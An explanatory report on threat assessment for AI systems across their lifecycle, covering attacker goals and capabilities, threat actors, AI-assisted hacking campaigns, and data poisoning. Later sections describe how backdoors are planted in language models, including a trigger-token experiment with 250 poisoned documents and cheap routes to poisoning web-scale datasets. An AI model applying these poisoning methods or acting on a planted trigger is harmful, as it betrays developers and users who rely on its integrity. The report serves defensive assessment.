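# Who attacks AI systems, and how, at each stage of their lifecycle

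## Setting the scope: lifecycle stages, assets and kinds of harm

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with attacks on artificial-intelligence systems. These systems run on ordinary servers and software and share their weaknesses, so an attacker can break into them with a stolen password. They also have weaknesses that most other software lacks, because their behaviour comes largely from data rather than from rules written by programmers. A threat assessment has to cover both kinds of weakness at every stage, from collecting the data to wiping the disks.

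### How a model is built and used

The core of an AI system is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a name or a question into an answer. The function contains adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets. In supervised learning, a common method, developers collect examples and attach the right answer, or label, to each one. The training program feeds the examples to the model in batches, measures how far each output is from its label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers hold back part of the data, often about a fifth, to test the model on examples that were not used in training. They then deploy the model, which means connecting it to live inputs and real users.

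Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, go through more rounds of training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the sequence with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The developer first pre-trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast amount of low-quality internet text, then fine-tunes it on a small set of ideal answers. Finally, the developer builds a second model that scores answers the way human raters would, and uses those scores to train the first model to give answers people prefer.

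Many organisations build applications around a language model they did not train, either renting access from the developer or downloading the weights. They write a system prompt, which is standing instructions in ordinary language that the software places before each user's question. Many also add retrieval, in which the software searches a store of documents for relevant passages and pastes them into the model's input. The instructions, question and documents all reach the model as one stream of text, with no separate channel for commands. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses in language-model applications to this.

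### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) first mapped threats to AI in December 2020, in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*. The report distinguishes protecting AI, using AI to defend other systems, and using AI maliciously. The last category is untidy because it includes both attacks aimed at AI systems and conventional attacks that AI makes more effective.

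For an assessor, the useful test is whether the target is an AI system. Someone who corrupts a fraud detector's training data has attacked AI, even if the only tool was a text editor, whereas someone who guesses passwords with a neural network has used AI to attack a victim who may own no AI. Much of the news concerns attacks that use AI. In November 2026, for example, Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reported an ENISA warning about them. The use of AI in attacks affects the security of AI systems mainly where it changes who has the skill to attack them.

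### The lifecycle

ENISA divided the life of an AI system into twelve stages. Guidance on AI data security dated 23 May 2025 uses six stages, taken from NIST, and matches each to the data risks that arise there. It was issued by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2025), and five partners: the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

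| Stage in the 2025 guidance | ENISA's stages, and what happens in them | Data risks, per ASD's ACSC and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Business goal definition: decide what question the model must answer | Supply chain |
| Collect and process data | Data ingestion: gather data from its sources. Data exploration: look for gaps and patterns. Pre-processing: clean the data, convert it to numbers, label it. Feature selection: keep the most informative variables | Supply chain; poisoned data |
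| Build and use model | Model selection: choose the type of model. Training: fit the weights. Tuning: adjust settings that training cannot learn. Transfer learning: train further a model that someone else has already trained | Supply chain; poisoned data |
| Verify and validate | No separate stage; testing falls within training and tuning | Supply chain; poisoned data |
| Deploy and use | Model deployment: put the model into service | Supply chain; poisoned data; drift |
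| Operate and monitor | Model maintenance: watch results and retrain. Business understanding: check whether the model earns its cost | Supply chain; poisoned data; drift |

The supply-chain risk is that third-party data contains errors or malicious material, which can then pass into every model built on it. Poisoned data is data that someone has altered on purpose. Drift happens without an attacker, as the world or the sensor that measures it slowly changes until live inputs no longer resemble the training data and accuracy falls.

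The 2025 scheme came nearly four and a half years after ENISA's and is more cautious about data. ENISA assumed, in a footnote to its lifecycle, that the sources of data were already secure. The 2025 agencies warn against assuming this of datasets collected from the web. They also treat verification as recurring whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, so the stages form a loop. Neither scheme covers disposal in much detail. ENISA mentions it when describing AI systems in general but does not include it among its twelve stages, while the 2025 agencies place secure deletion under operation and advise owners to erase drives before reusing or retiring them.

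Ownership of the lifecycle has also changed. ENISA's sequence best fits a company that builds a model from its own data, with transfer learning as one stage among many. In generative AI, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application. None of them sees the whole lifecycle, and the last in the chain has to accept much of the others' work without verifying it.

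### What there is to protect

ENISA defines an asset as anything that has value to a person or organisation and therefore needs protection. It sorted the assets of AI systems into six groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | The labelled examples that train a model |
| Model | The trained model, including its weights |
| Actors | The cloud provider that supplies computing power |
| Processes | Data labelling |
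| Environment and tools | A software library of ready-made learning algorithms |
| Artefacts | An access control list, which records who may read or change a file |

People and procedures count as assets because a labelling process can go wrong while every file stays intact, and a cloud provider adds its own risks of data breaches and weak logins. The grouping still works for current systems, but the detailed entries need additions. For example, ENISA listed data indexes, which a retrieval chatbot depends on, but not system prompts.

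### Threat, vulnerability, risk

ENISA took its account of risk from ISO 27005, a widely used risk management standard. Under that standard, risks emerge when "threats abuse vulnerabilities of assets to generate harm for the organisation". A threat is something that could harm an asset, such as a thief or a flood. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the harm happen. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be.

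An example from ENISA shows the difference between a vulnerability and a threat. A company allows a group of sensors to update a dataset. Later, somebody adds that group to several larger groups, and it becomes hard to check which permissions each sensor has inherited. The vulnerability is this unclear set of permissions, and the threat is that an untrusted source becomes able to write false readings to the dataset. The level of risk depends on who could exploit the permissions and what the company does with the readings, and a general list of threats cannot specify either.

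Security specialists describe harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something. Integrity means that data and systems stay correct and that nobody changes them without authority. Availability means that data and systems are usable when people need them. A training set loses confidentiality if a thief copies it, integrity if a saboteur alters it, and availability if a failed disk destroys it.

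ENISA considered ten further properties, including safety, robustness, explainability and the protection of personal data, and derived each from the basic three. For instance, a loss of integrity or availability may compromise safety, and a loss of integrity may also compromise accountability. An assessor can therefore start by checking the basic three for each asset, and consider the other ten once it is clear what could fail.

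### Sorting attacks by goal, stage and access

NIST's classification starts from the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals.

| Goal | What the attacker wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | To deny other people timely and reliable use of the system | Queries designed to consume excessive computing power |
| Integrity violation | To make the system perform wrongly, in a way that suits the attacker | A doctored stop sign that a vehicle's camera reads as a speed limit |
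| Privacy compromise | To obtain restricted information about the training data, the model or the documents it can reach | Working out whether a patient's record was in a training set |
| Misuse enablement | To get round limits that the owner has placed on what the system will produce | A "jailbreak", a prompt that defeats a chatbot's refusals |

Availability and integrity carry over from the three classic security properties, and "privacy" here covers what security specialists usually call confidentiality. Misuse enablement has no counterpart among the three. A jailbroken chatbot may leak nothing, stay online and give its user exactly what they asked for, yet the harm may fall on someone else. Vassilev and colleagues added misuse enablement as an attacker's goal for generative systems, because their developers try to restrict dangerous outputs.

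A single technique can serve several goals. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a document that a chatbot reads. The NIST index lists this technique under availability, integrity and privacy. It is therefore safer to record an attack's method and goal separately.

The second dimension is timing. Training-time attacks corrupt the data, the model or the code before anyone uses the trained model. Deployment-time attacks target a finished model through what people send it or what it reads. Some attacks need both stages. To exploit a backdoor in an image classifier, for example, an attacker typically plants a pattern in the training data and later presents the same pattern to the deployed model.

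Then there is what the attacker can touch. For generative systems Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities:

- training data control, the power to insert or change examples;
- query access, the power to send the model prompts;
- resource control, the power to change documents or web pages that the model will read while in use;
- model control, the power to change the weights, for example through a public fine-tuning service.

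Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system, which is separate from how much access they have. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and uses the same interface as any customer. Gray-box attacks fall in between. By this definition, someone who downloads openly released weights but doesn't know what data produced them is a gray-box attacker. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since they require no inside information, and white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. An outsider who extracts a model's weights through queries can then use methods that need inside knowledge.

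NIST deliberately limits its scope to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leaves accidents and conventional break-ins to other frameworks. An assessor who used only NIST's framework would have precise terms for describing poisoning but no category for the theft of an administrator's password.

### ENISA's list and its five steps

ENISA used a broader scope and identified 74 threats in eight categories: deliberate abuse; eavesdropping, interception and hijacking; physical attacks; unintentional damage; failures and malfunctions; outages; disasters; and legal threats, such as a supplier's breach of contract. Deliberate abuse is by far the largest category, with close to forty entries. Some threats appear more than once because the same damage, such as wrong labels in a training set, can be malicious or accidental.

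The list's breadth makes it a useful check against overlooking mundane causes of failure, but it is a weaker guide to priorities. ENISA did not rate likelihood, leaving that to sector-specific assessments, and several entries overlap heavily. The list also predates the spread of chatbots and omits prompt injection.

ENISA's method is less dated than its inventory. The example below applies its five steps to a manufacturer that gives its staff a chatbot to search internal documents. The company rents a language model, copies contracts, manuals and personnel files into a searchable index, and writes a system prompt.

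1. **Set objectives.** Decide which security properties the system must have. The chatbot should reveal a document only to staff who may open it, report its contents correctly, and work during office hours.
2. **Survey the system.** Map the components and their links to outside systems: the rented model, the hosting company, the index, the search software, the staff login.
3. **Identify assets.** Pick out what needs protection, here the documents, the index, the system prompt and the stored conversations.
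4. **Identify threats.** Ask of each asset what could make it fail an objective. A personnel file might surface in an answer to the wrong employee.
5. **Identify vulnerabilities.** Establish, usually from attacks that have already happened elsewhere, whether this system would let the threat succeed. If the index ignores the permissions on the original files, it would.

ENISA itself stopped largely at the fourth step, because the fifth requires a particular system to examine.

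This survey covers each stage of the chatbot's lifecycle because different people can reach it at different times. While the AI company gathers training text, anyone who can publish on a page in the collection has some influence on the chatbot, including people who have never heard of the manufacturer. During fine-tuning, the people who write and compare sample answers can influence it. When the manufacturer assembles the application, the supplier of the search software and whoever sets permissions on the index can also affect it. Once the chatbot is running, every employee can query it, and a customer can reach it indirectly if a clerk saves their emailed complaint to an indexed folder. Administrators may be able to read the stored conversations. After the system is retired, someone who buys a disk that nobody erased may be able to read them too.

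In NIST's terms, the web publisher has training data control but no query access, the customer has only resource control, and the employee has query access but probably knows nothing about the weights. A staff login keeps the publisher and the customer from querying the chatbot, but it doesn't protect against a web page that entered the training data months earlier or the complaint already in the folder.

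## Deciding which adversaries to plan for

Not everyone who can reach a system wants to harm it. ENISA's 2020 report lists seven groups of threat actors, meaning people or organisations able and willing to cause harm. It gives motives and examples but ranks neither these groups nor its listed threats by likelihood. It also gives little information about the access each group starts with, which largely determines the lifecycle stage where that group can do the most damage.

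### Seven groups and where they start

Cybercriminals want money. ENISA's examples are hacking a chatbot to steal card details and using ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against the AI that runs a warehouse. Most criminals start outside with only an internet connection and get in through stolen passwords or unpatched software. Their best opportunity is usually when a system is running and holds customers' data. An AI account can also be worth stealing even if it holds no data, which ENISA did not mention. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on attackers who used the company's Claude models, describes how criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI access keys, the codes that let software use a paid model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

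Insiders are employees and contractors who already have access to an organisation's networks. A malicious insider may steal or sabotage a training dataset, for money or out of resentment, and needs little technical skill to do it. That access matters most while the organisation is collecting data and training the model, when a few altered labels or a copied file can easily escape notice. A careless insider can corrupt a dataset or set the wrong permissions on a folder by accident at any stage. Malicious and careless insiders need different defences, since vetting does not prevent honest mistakes. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about the theft of model weights, and they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

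States look for weaknesses in AI systems to damage another country or gather intelligence. They have money, specialist staff and time, and can recruit an employee or compromise a supplier years before they need the access. They can attack any stage, but the building stage suits them best because it rewards patience. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking espionage operator, whom it links to the state hacking group Midnight Blizzard, recently stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, a target closely related to AI. The operator then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts.

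Terrorists seek physical damage or loss of life. ENISA gives the hypothetical example of hijacking driverless cars to use as weapons. Terrorists would probably start as outsiders and attack during deployment, and they would need to target a system that controls something physical.

Hacktivists act mainly from ideology. ENISA suggested that they might break into an AI system just to show it can be done, and that groups worried about the dangers of AI might do so for publicity. Hacktivists need a visible target, so they too are most likely to attack a service that is already open to the public.

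Unskilled attackers, often called script kiddies, run programs that other people wrote. They may want money or have a political cause, and they start with the same public interface as any user. Chatbots are unusually easy for them to attack, because the attack can be a paragraph copied from a web forum.

Competitors want market share. They can afford good engineers and may start with legitimate access, as paying customers of the model they hope to copy. They can also hire people who helped build it. Their access is most useful during deployment, when they can send the model as many questions as its owner allows.

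The table compares these groups across the lifecycle stages, counting testing as part of building. Bold marks the stage where an actor's usual starting access is most useful, and a dash marks a stage where that access offers little opportunity.

| Actor | Collecting data | Building and training | Deployment and use | Operation and disposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercriminals | Sell tainted data | Steal developers' passwords; tamper with software packages | **Steal data or access keys; extort the owner** | Steal stored conversations |
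| Malicious insiders | **Alter or copy the dataset** | **Copy the weights; change the code** | Leak the system prompt | Read logs; take disks |
| Careless insiders | Mislabel examples; include confidential records | Install an unsafe download | Set wrong permissions | Forget to erase a disk |
| States | Plant content in public sources | **Compromise a supplier; recruit a developer; steal the weights** | Mislead a military or surveillance system | Keep long-term access to stored data |
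| Terrorists | – | – | **Take control of a vehicle or machine** | – |
| Hacktivists | Publish misleading content | – | **Knock the service offline; provoke embarrassing output** | Leak stored conversations |
| Unskilled attackers | – | – | **Reuse published prompts and scripts** | Open a database left unprotected online |
| Competitors | – | Hire people who know the methods | **Copy the model's abilities through queries** | – |

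Most outside attackers act at deployment, because the public first gets access then. Fewer actors can interfere while the system is being built, but damage done at that stage carries over into every later one. The number of likely attackers at each stage is therefore a poor guide to where an organisation should spend its money.

### The list against the evidence of 2026

An organisation that already keeps a list of adversaries for its other systems can reuse it for AI and concentrate on the new attack routes. *L’IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a short survey by France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, supports this approach. ANSSI judges that the people likely to target AI systems seem similar to those who attack conventional ones, but that their routes differ. They might feed corrupted data into training, insert a backdoor when developers integrate the model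 into other software, or extract confidential information by querying the model. ANSSI words this judgement cautiously, covers only generative AI, and gives no count of attacks to support it. Still, the groups it describes want money, secrets or attention, which they could also get by attacking AI systems.

Competitors need more weight now than in 2020, when ENISA listed them last, after what it called the traditional threat actors. ENISA included them because some companies were increasingly showing an intent to attack rivals. The US government has since issued an advisory on distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. Anthropic's 2026 report includes illicit distillation among its seven areas of harm, alongside fraud and weapons development. Competitors now belong near the top of the list for a company that sells access to its own model.

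Statistics on motive are harder to use. In its annual survey of threats to the European Union, which covers all of 2025, ENISA (2026) attributes 57.3% of recorded incidents to ideology, 29.3% to financial motives and 5.9% to cyberespionage by state-linked groups. These shares describe attacks on every kind of target, from ministries to shipping firms, rather than AI systems specifically.

The shares also do not measure harm. Just over half of the recorded activity was denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Hacktivists launched many of these attacks, which take few resources to launch and are easy to notice. ENISA considers financially motivated incidents, particularly ransomware, the most damaging in the short term. Espionage probably accounts for more than its recorded 5.9% of activity, because spies try not to be noticed. National security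 experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The mix of attackers also depends on the target. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that three-quarters of the past year's cyberattacks on British critical infrastructure could be traced to hostile states, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. Horne was referring to hospitals, power, water and finance, whereas ENISA counted incidents across the whole economy. An electricity company that planned its defences around the European average would badly underestimate the threat from states.

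Criminals, hacktivists and state-linked groups are becoming harder to tell apart. ENISA saw a resurgence in 2025 of state-linked groups hacking for money, and expects all three kinds of attacker to keep using similar tools and ways of breaking in. An assessor can still use motive to work out which assets an attacker would want, but needs to know the attacker's access and capability to work out which methods they could use.

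### Grading what an attacker can do

RAND's report on protecting model weights grades attackers' operations on a scale of operational capacity (OC), from OC1 to OC5. The grade combines their funding, expertise, number of people, technical infrastructure and any access they already have. Each level includes all the abilities of the levels below it.

Each level of attacker has a matching level of security that an organisation would need to withstand it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five levels of attacker and sets out the measures needed to protect a developer's techniques and know-how, rather than its weights. These measures give an idea of what each step up in security would require.

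| Level | Kind of operation | What protecting know-how at this level involves |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Basic security hygiene |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Good industry practice |
| OC3 | Organised cybercrime and insiders | Formal classification of data, a programme against insider threats, separated networks, checks on suppliers |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
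| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stricter versions of the OC4 measures, some of them possibly unachievable without government help |

To compare attackers at different levels of capability, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. For each method, experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation at each level was to succeed against an average technology company with ordinary protection. Eight methods scored 1 for every level up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. An organisation has a reason to defend against those eight only if it expects a capable state to attack.

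The scores summarise expert opinion and are least reliable for states, where the stakes are highest. The experts agreed much less about states than about weak attackers, and most of them thought the feasibility of AI-specific methods was very uncertain. RAND also warns against judging a state by the price of an attack. A previously unknown flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy, but an agency that already owns one can reuse it for far less.

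A single scale also hides differences in access. OC3 covers both a criminal gang with its own servers and a disgruntled employee who has never written an attack program, and RAND scores each method by whoever in that group is best at it. The scale was built for the theft of model weights, so it leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection. The customer in the earlier example, whose emailed complaint ends up in a manufacturer's chatbot index, might rank no higher than OC1 but could still plant instructions there. An assessor should therefore record capability and access separately.

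Choosing too low a level leaves some methods of attack entirely undefended. A company that trains one of the world's most capable models but prepares only for opportunistic criminals may patch its servers promptly and still have no defence against an intelligence agency that recruits one of its engineers. If the model's weights were stolen, the loss would be permanent because the company could not recall the copy. The thief would need only computing power and knowledge of the model's structure to run it. RAND counted one clear leak of weights by 2024 and a second that was arguable, each involving a model that was then among the world's best.

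Choosing too high a level causes different problems. If the manufacturer prepared for OC5, it might move its chatbot into a sealed facility and forbid staff to use it from their own desks. Employees who still needed answers would probably paste contracts into a public chatbot instead. The company could also spend all that money without fixing the fault most likely to hurt it, an index that ignores the permissions on personnel files.

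An organisation can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2, because it judged that adversaries are more likely to target the weights. The manufacturer rents its model, so protecting the weights is its supplier's responsibility. The manufacturer might plan for OC3 adversaries when protecting personnel files and OC2 adversaries when protecting product manuals.

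### How AI tools strengthen weaker attackers

These grades can go out of date quickly, because attackers now use AI too. In January 2024, the NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* predicted that AI would make attacks easier for novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists. By February 2026, ANSSI was reporting that the most mature groups used generative AI as one more general-purpose tool, for tasks such as writing deceptive messages in several languages or researching targets faster, while beginners used it to learn by asking technical questions. Attackers who wanted a chatbot without safeguards could rent one on criminal forums for about a hundred dollars a month.

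Anthropic's report covers December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself. The attackers used agent frameworks, programs that connect a language model to hacking tools. The model runs a scan, reads the result, chooses the next command and tries again if it fails. People still picked the targets and looked through what the agents stole. A hacktivist with stolen access keys, several unconnected criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judges that a year earlier each campaign would have needed many skilled operators.

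The ShinyHunters cases show how attackers save time. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In another intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In a third operation, AI agents did nearly all of the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

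Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical misuse. Anthropic itself also estimated how much difference AI made. The report is therefore good evidence of what a small group can now do, but much weaker evidence of how often such groups do it.

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent frameworks, especially one called Artex, which the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use. Attackers ran these frameworks on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers, so a commercial provider can't necessarily stop them by closing an account. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice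 would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Anthropic and the NCSC are measuring different things, so their accounts do not conflict. The NCSC sees no new capability when it compares the agents' tools with those attackers could already get, while Anthropic describes a collapse in the number of skilled people needed to use them. Of the five ingredients in RAND's scale, AI supplies expertise and labour and makes both cheaper. It does not give a lone attacker a bribed employee, a physical way into a data centre or the legal powers of a state. Planners can reasonably assume that many OC1 and OC2 attackers can now match the digital methods of OC3, and leave the human and physical methods where RAND put them.

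Persistence matters as much as skill. RAND's scores refer to a single operation, but the chance that somebody gets through rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Real attempts on the same system are not independent, because a patch that stops one may stop them all. But an agent that costs little to run can try every forgotten server and old password, where a person would have given up. The NCSC noted that current frameworks are easy to detect because they make a lot of noise on a network, but warned that future ones might not be.

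The NCSC's reassurance about familiar weaknesses may not last either. On 1 December, a week after its warning, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that nobody had planted a flaw in the test for the models to find. Ten months earlier, ANSSI had said it had not identified any AI system able to carry out every stage of an attack alone.

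Opportunistic attackers also look for AI deployments. Anthropic's list of their methods includes prompt injection against installations of LiteLLM and OpenClaw, open-source programs for connecting to language models and running AI agents. Because attackers can scan automatically, a small company with an experimental agent on the internet can no longer rely on being unknown, which might once have protected it.

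Attackers' aims have changed much less than their methods. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. An assessor can therefore keep the same list of motives for years, but should revisit the capability grades every few months.

### A shortlist for the manufacturer

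For the manufacturer's chatbot, for example, careless insiders come first, because they need no motive to cause harm and one wrong permission is enough. Cybercriminals come next, because they can use personnel files for extortion and the company's access key is worth stealing. With AI tools, even a modest gang should be graded OC3 for digital methods. Unskilled attackers want much the same things and can rent similar tools, so the defences against cybercriminals should also cover most of what unskilled attackers try.

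A malicious employee could use the chatbot to look for colleagues' salaries, or copy contracts before leaving for a rival. The rival would like to see the prices in those contracts, but has no reason to copy a model that anyone can rent. Hacktivists matter only if the company is politically controversial, and even then would probably attack its public website before an internal tool. The company doesn't need to plan for terrorists, since the chatbot controls no machinery.

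Whether the factory should plan for attacks by a state depends on what it makes. A maker of garden furniture would waste money planning for OC4. But the Russian-speaking operator in Anthropic's report copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that made drone components, so even a small supplier of such parts should assume that an intelligence service may want its documents.

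## Data collection and training: poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, suits attackers who cannot break into a developer's systems, because much of the data comes from outside those systems.

### How poison gets into a training set

The open web is the widest route. Developers pre-train language models on text that crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, collect from billions of addresses. Anyone can publish a page, and many sites also let strangers write on pages they do not own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left under an article would reach a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then inserted their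 own text into saved copies of such pages, to avoid harming live sites, and ran the copies through a published data-cleaning process. The software that reduces a page to plain text kept 71.9% of the comments, and the language and quality filters kept 5.5% of the pages that remained. The chance for a page picked at random is the product of the three:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Wikipedia, by comparison, supplies 0.067% of the documents in the training collection they studied. Developers with private filters may get a different result.

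Public datasets offer a more direct route. Some are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the files from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could buy an expired domain on the list and serve new content to everyone who downloaded the dataset later. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M this way would cost about $60, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). That share is about 40,000 of the dataset's some 400 million captioned images. Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on sources such as Wikipedia, which dataset builders copy at predictable times. A false edit made just before the copy stays in the dataset even if a moderator removes it from the site minutes later.

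Hired labellers and users can also poison training data, according to *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026). Labellers can attach wrong answers to examples, and some systems learn from their conversations with users. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its exchanges on Twitter in 2016, and users quickly got it to post abusive messages. Attackers can also exploit federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model together and each sends the others only its changes to the weights. The others can't see the records behind those changes, so a dishonest member can compute them from poisoned data.

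### What the poison does to the model

Training adjusts the model's weights to fit poisoned examples just as it does for clean ones. The effect depends on what the attacker wants the finished model to do.

Some attackers only want to make the model worse. They might swap labels at random or add nonsense to the training text. Developers can notice this relatively easily, because their ordinary tests show the drop in quality. In the experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), the damage from nonsense text depended on the model's size and on how far its training had progressed.

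An attacker can also target only particular outputs. Graf and colleagues poisoned pre-training data with short passages that praised one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, originally preferred the praised company in 52.5% of test pairs. That rose to 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.5% at 0.1%.

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and then does what the attacker wants. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor because they don't include the trigger.

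All three aims fit one formal problem. Let D be the clean data, P the poisoned examples, θ the model's weights, and ℓ(θ; z) the loss, or error, of a model with weights θ on example z. Training looks for the weights that make the total loss smallest:

θ*(P) = argmin over θ of Σ ℓ(θ; z), summed over every z in D and P

The attacker can supply at most n examples and chooses them to make a different quantity small:

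minimise A(θ*(P)) over P, where P has at most n examples

A measures how far the finished model falls short of the attacker's goal.

| Aim | What A measures |
|---|---|
| Degrade the model | The negative of its error on ordinary inputs, so A falls as the model gets worse |
| Change particular outputs | The loss on the attacker's preferred answers to chosen inputs |
| Install a backdoor | The loss on the attacker's output when the trigger is present, plus the loss on normal output when it is absent |

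The two problems are nested, because the attacker would have to train the whole model on a choice of P to find out how good it is. An outsider has neither the clean data nor the computing power to do this. In practice, most attackers write examples that display the behaviour they want and hope that the model learns it in training.

The formula also helps explain why it is hard to weaken a backdoor by adding clean text. Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so the model can fit the poisoned examples without doing worse on the others. A general preference for Citroen, with no trigger, is easier to weaken because clean articles about Renault train the model against it.

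### The 250-document experiment

Researchers who poisoned language models during pre-training used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would need more poisoned text to reach the same share. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They were mainly from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

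The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice that much text. In each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

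Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, `<SUDO>`, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The documents were meant to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic suggests that someone could put such a trigger on a website to make models useless whenever they retrieved the page.

The team tested the attack's success by having each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged.

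Training on 100 poisoned documents did not reliably install the backdoor in any model. Both 250 and 500 documents installed it in models of every size. With 250, the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 500, the models acquired the backdoor at more similar points in training. The largest model was no harder to poison than the smallest, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

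The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so these documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that data would have to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length (260 million tokens), roughly 620 times as many.

| Model size (weights) | Clean training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | 250 documents as a share |
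|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

Earlier researchers chose to test 0.1% but did not establish it as a minimum, so the important difference between the two columns is how the requirements grow. If the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would take about 22 times more work than the smallest, but the experiment found almost no increase.

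### Beyond gibberish

Writing gibberish is simple to learn, and more harmful behaviour may take more examples. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing chat models to obey dangerous requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But the number needed varies by behaviour, so 250 is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to give a model with 4 billion weights a backdoor that made hidden tool calls. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only at about 1,000.

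The original experiment also stopped before the later rounds of training that turn a pre-trained model into a product. In a side test with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. These results left open whether a backdoor planted through web data could survive until release.

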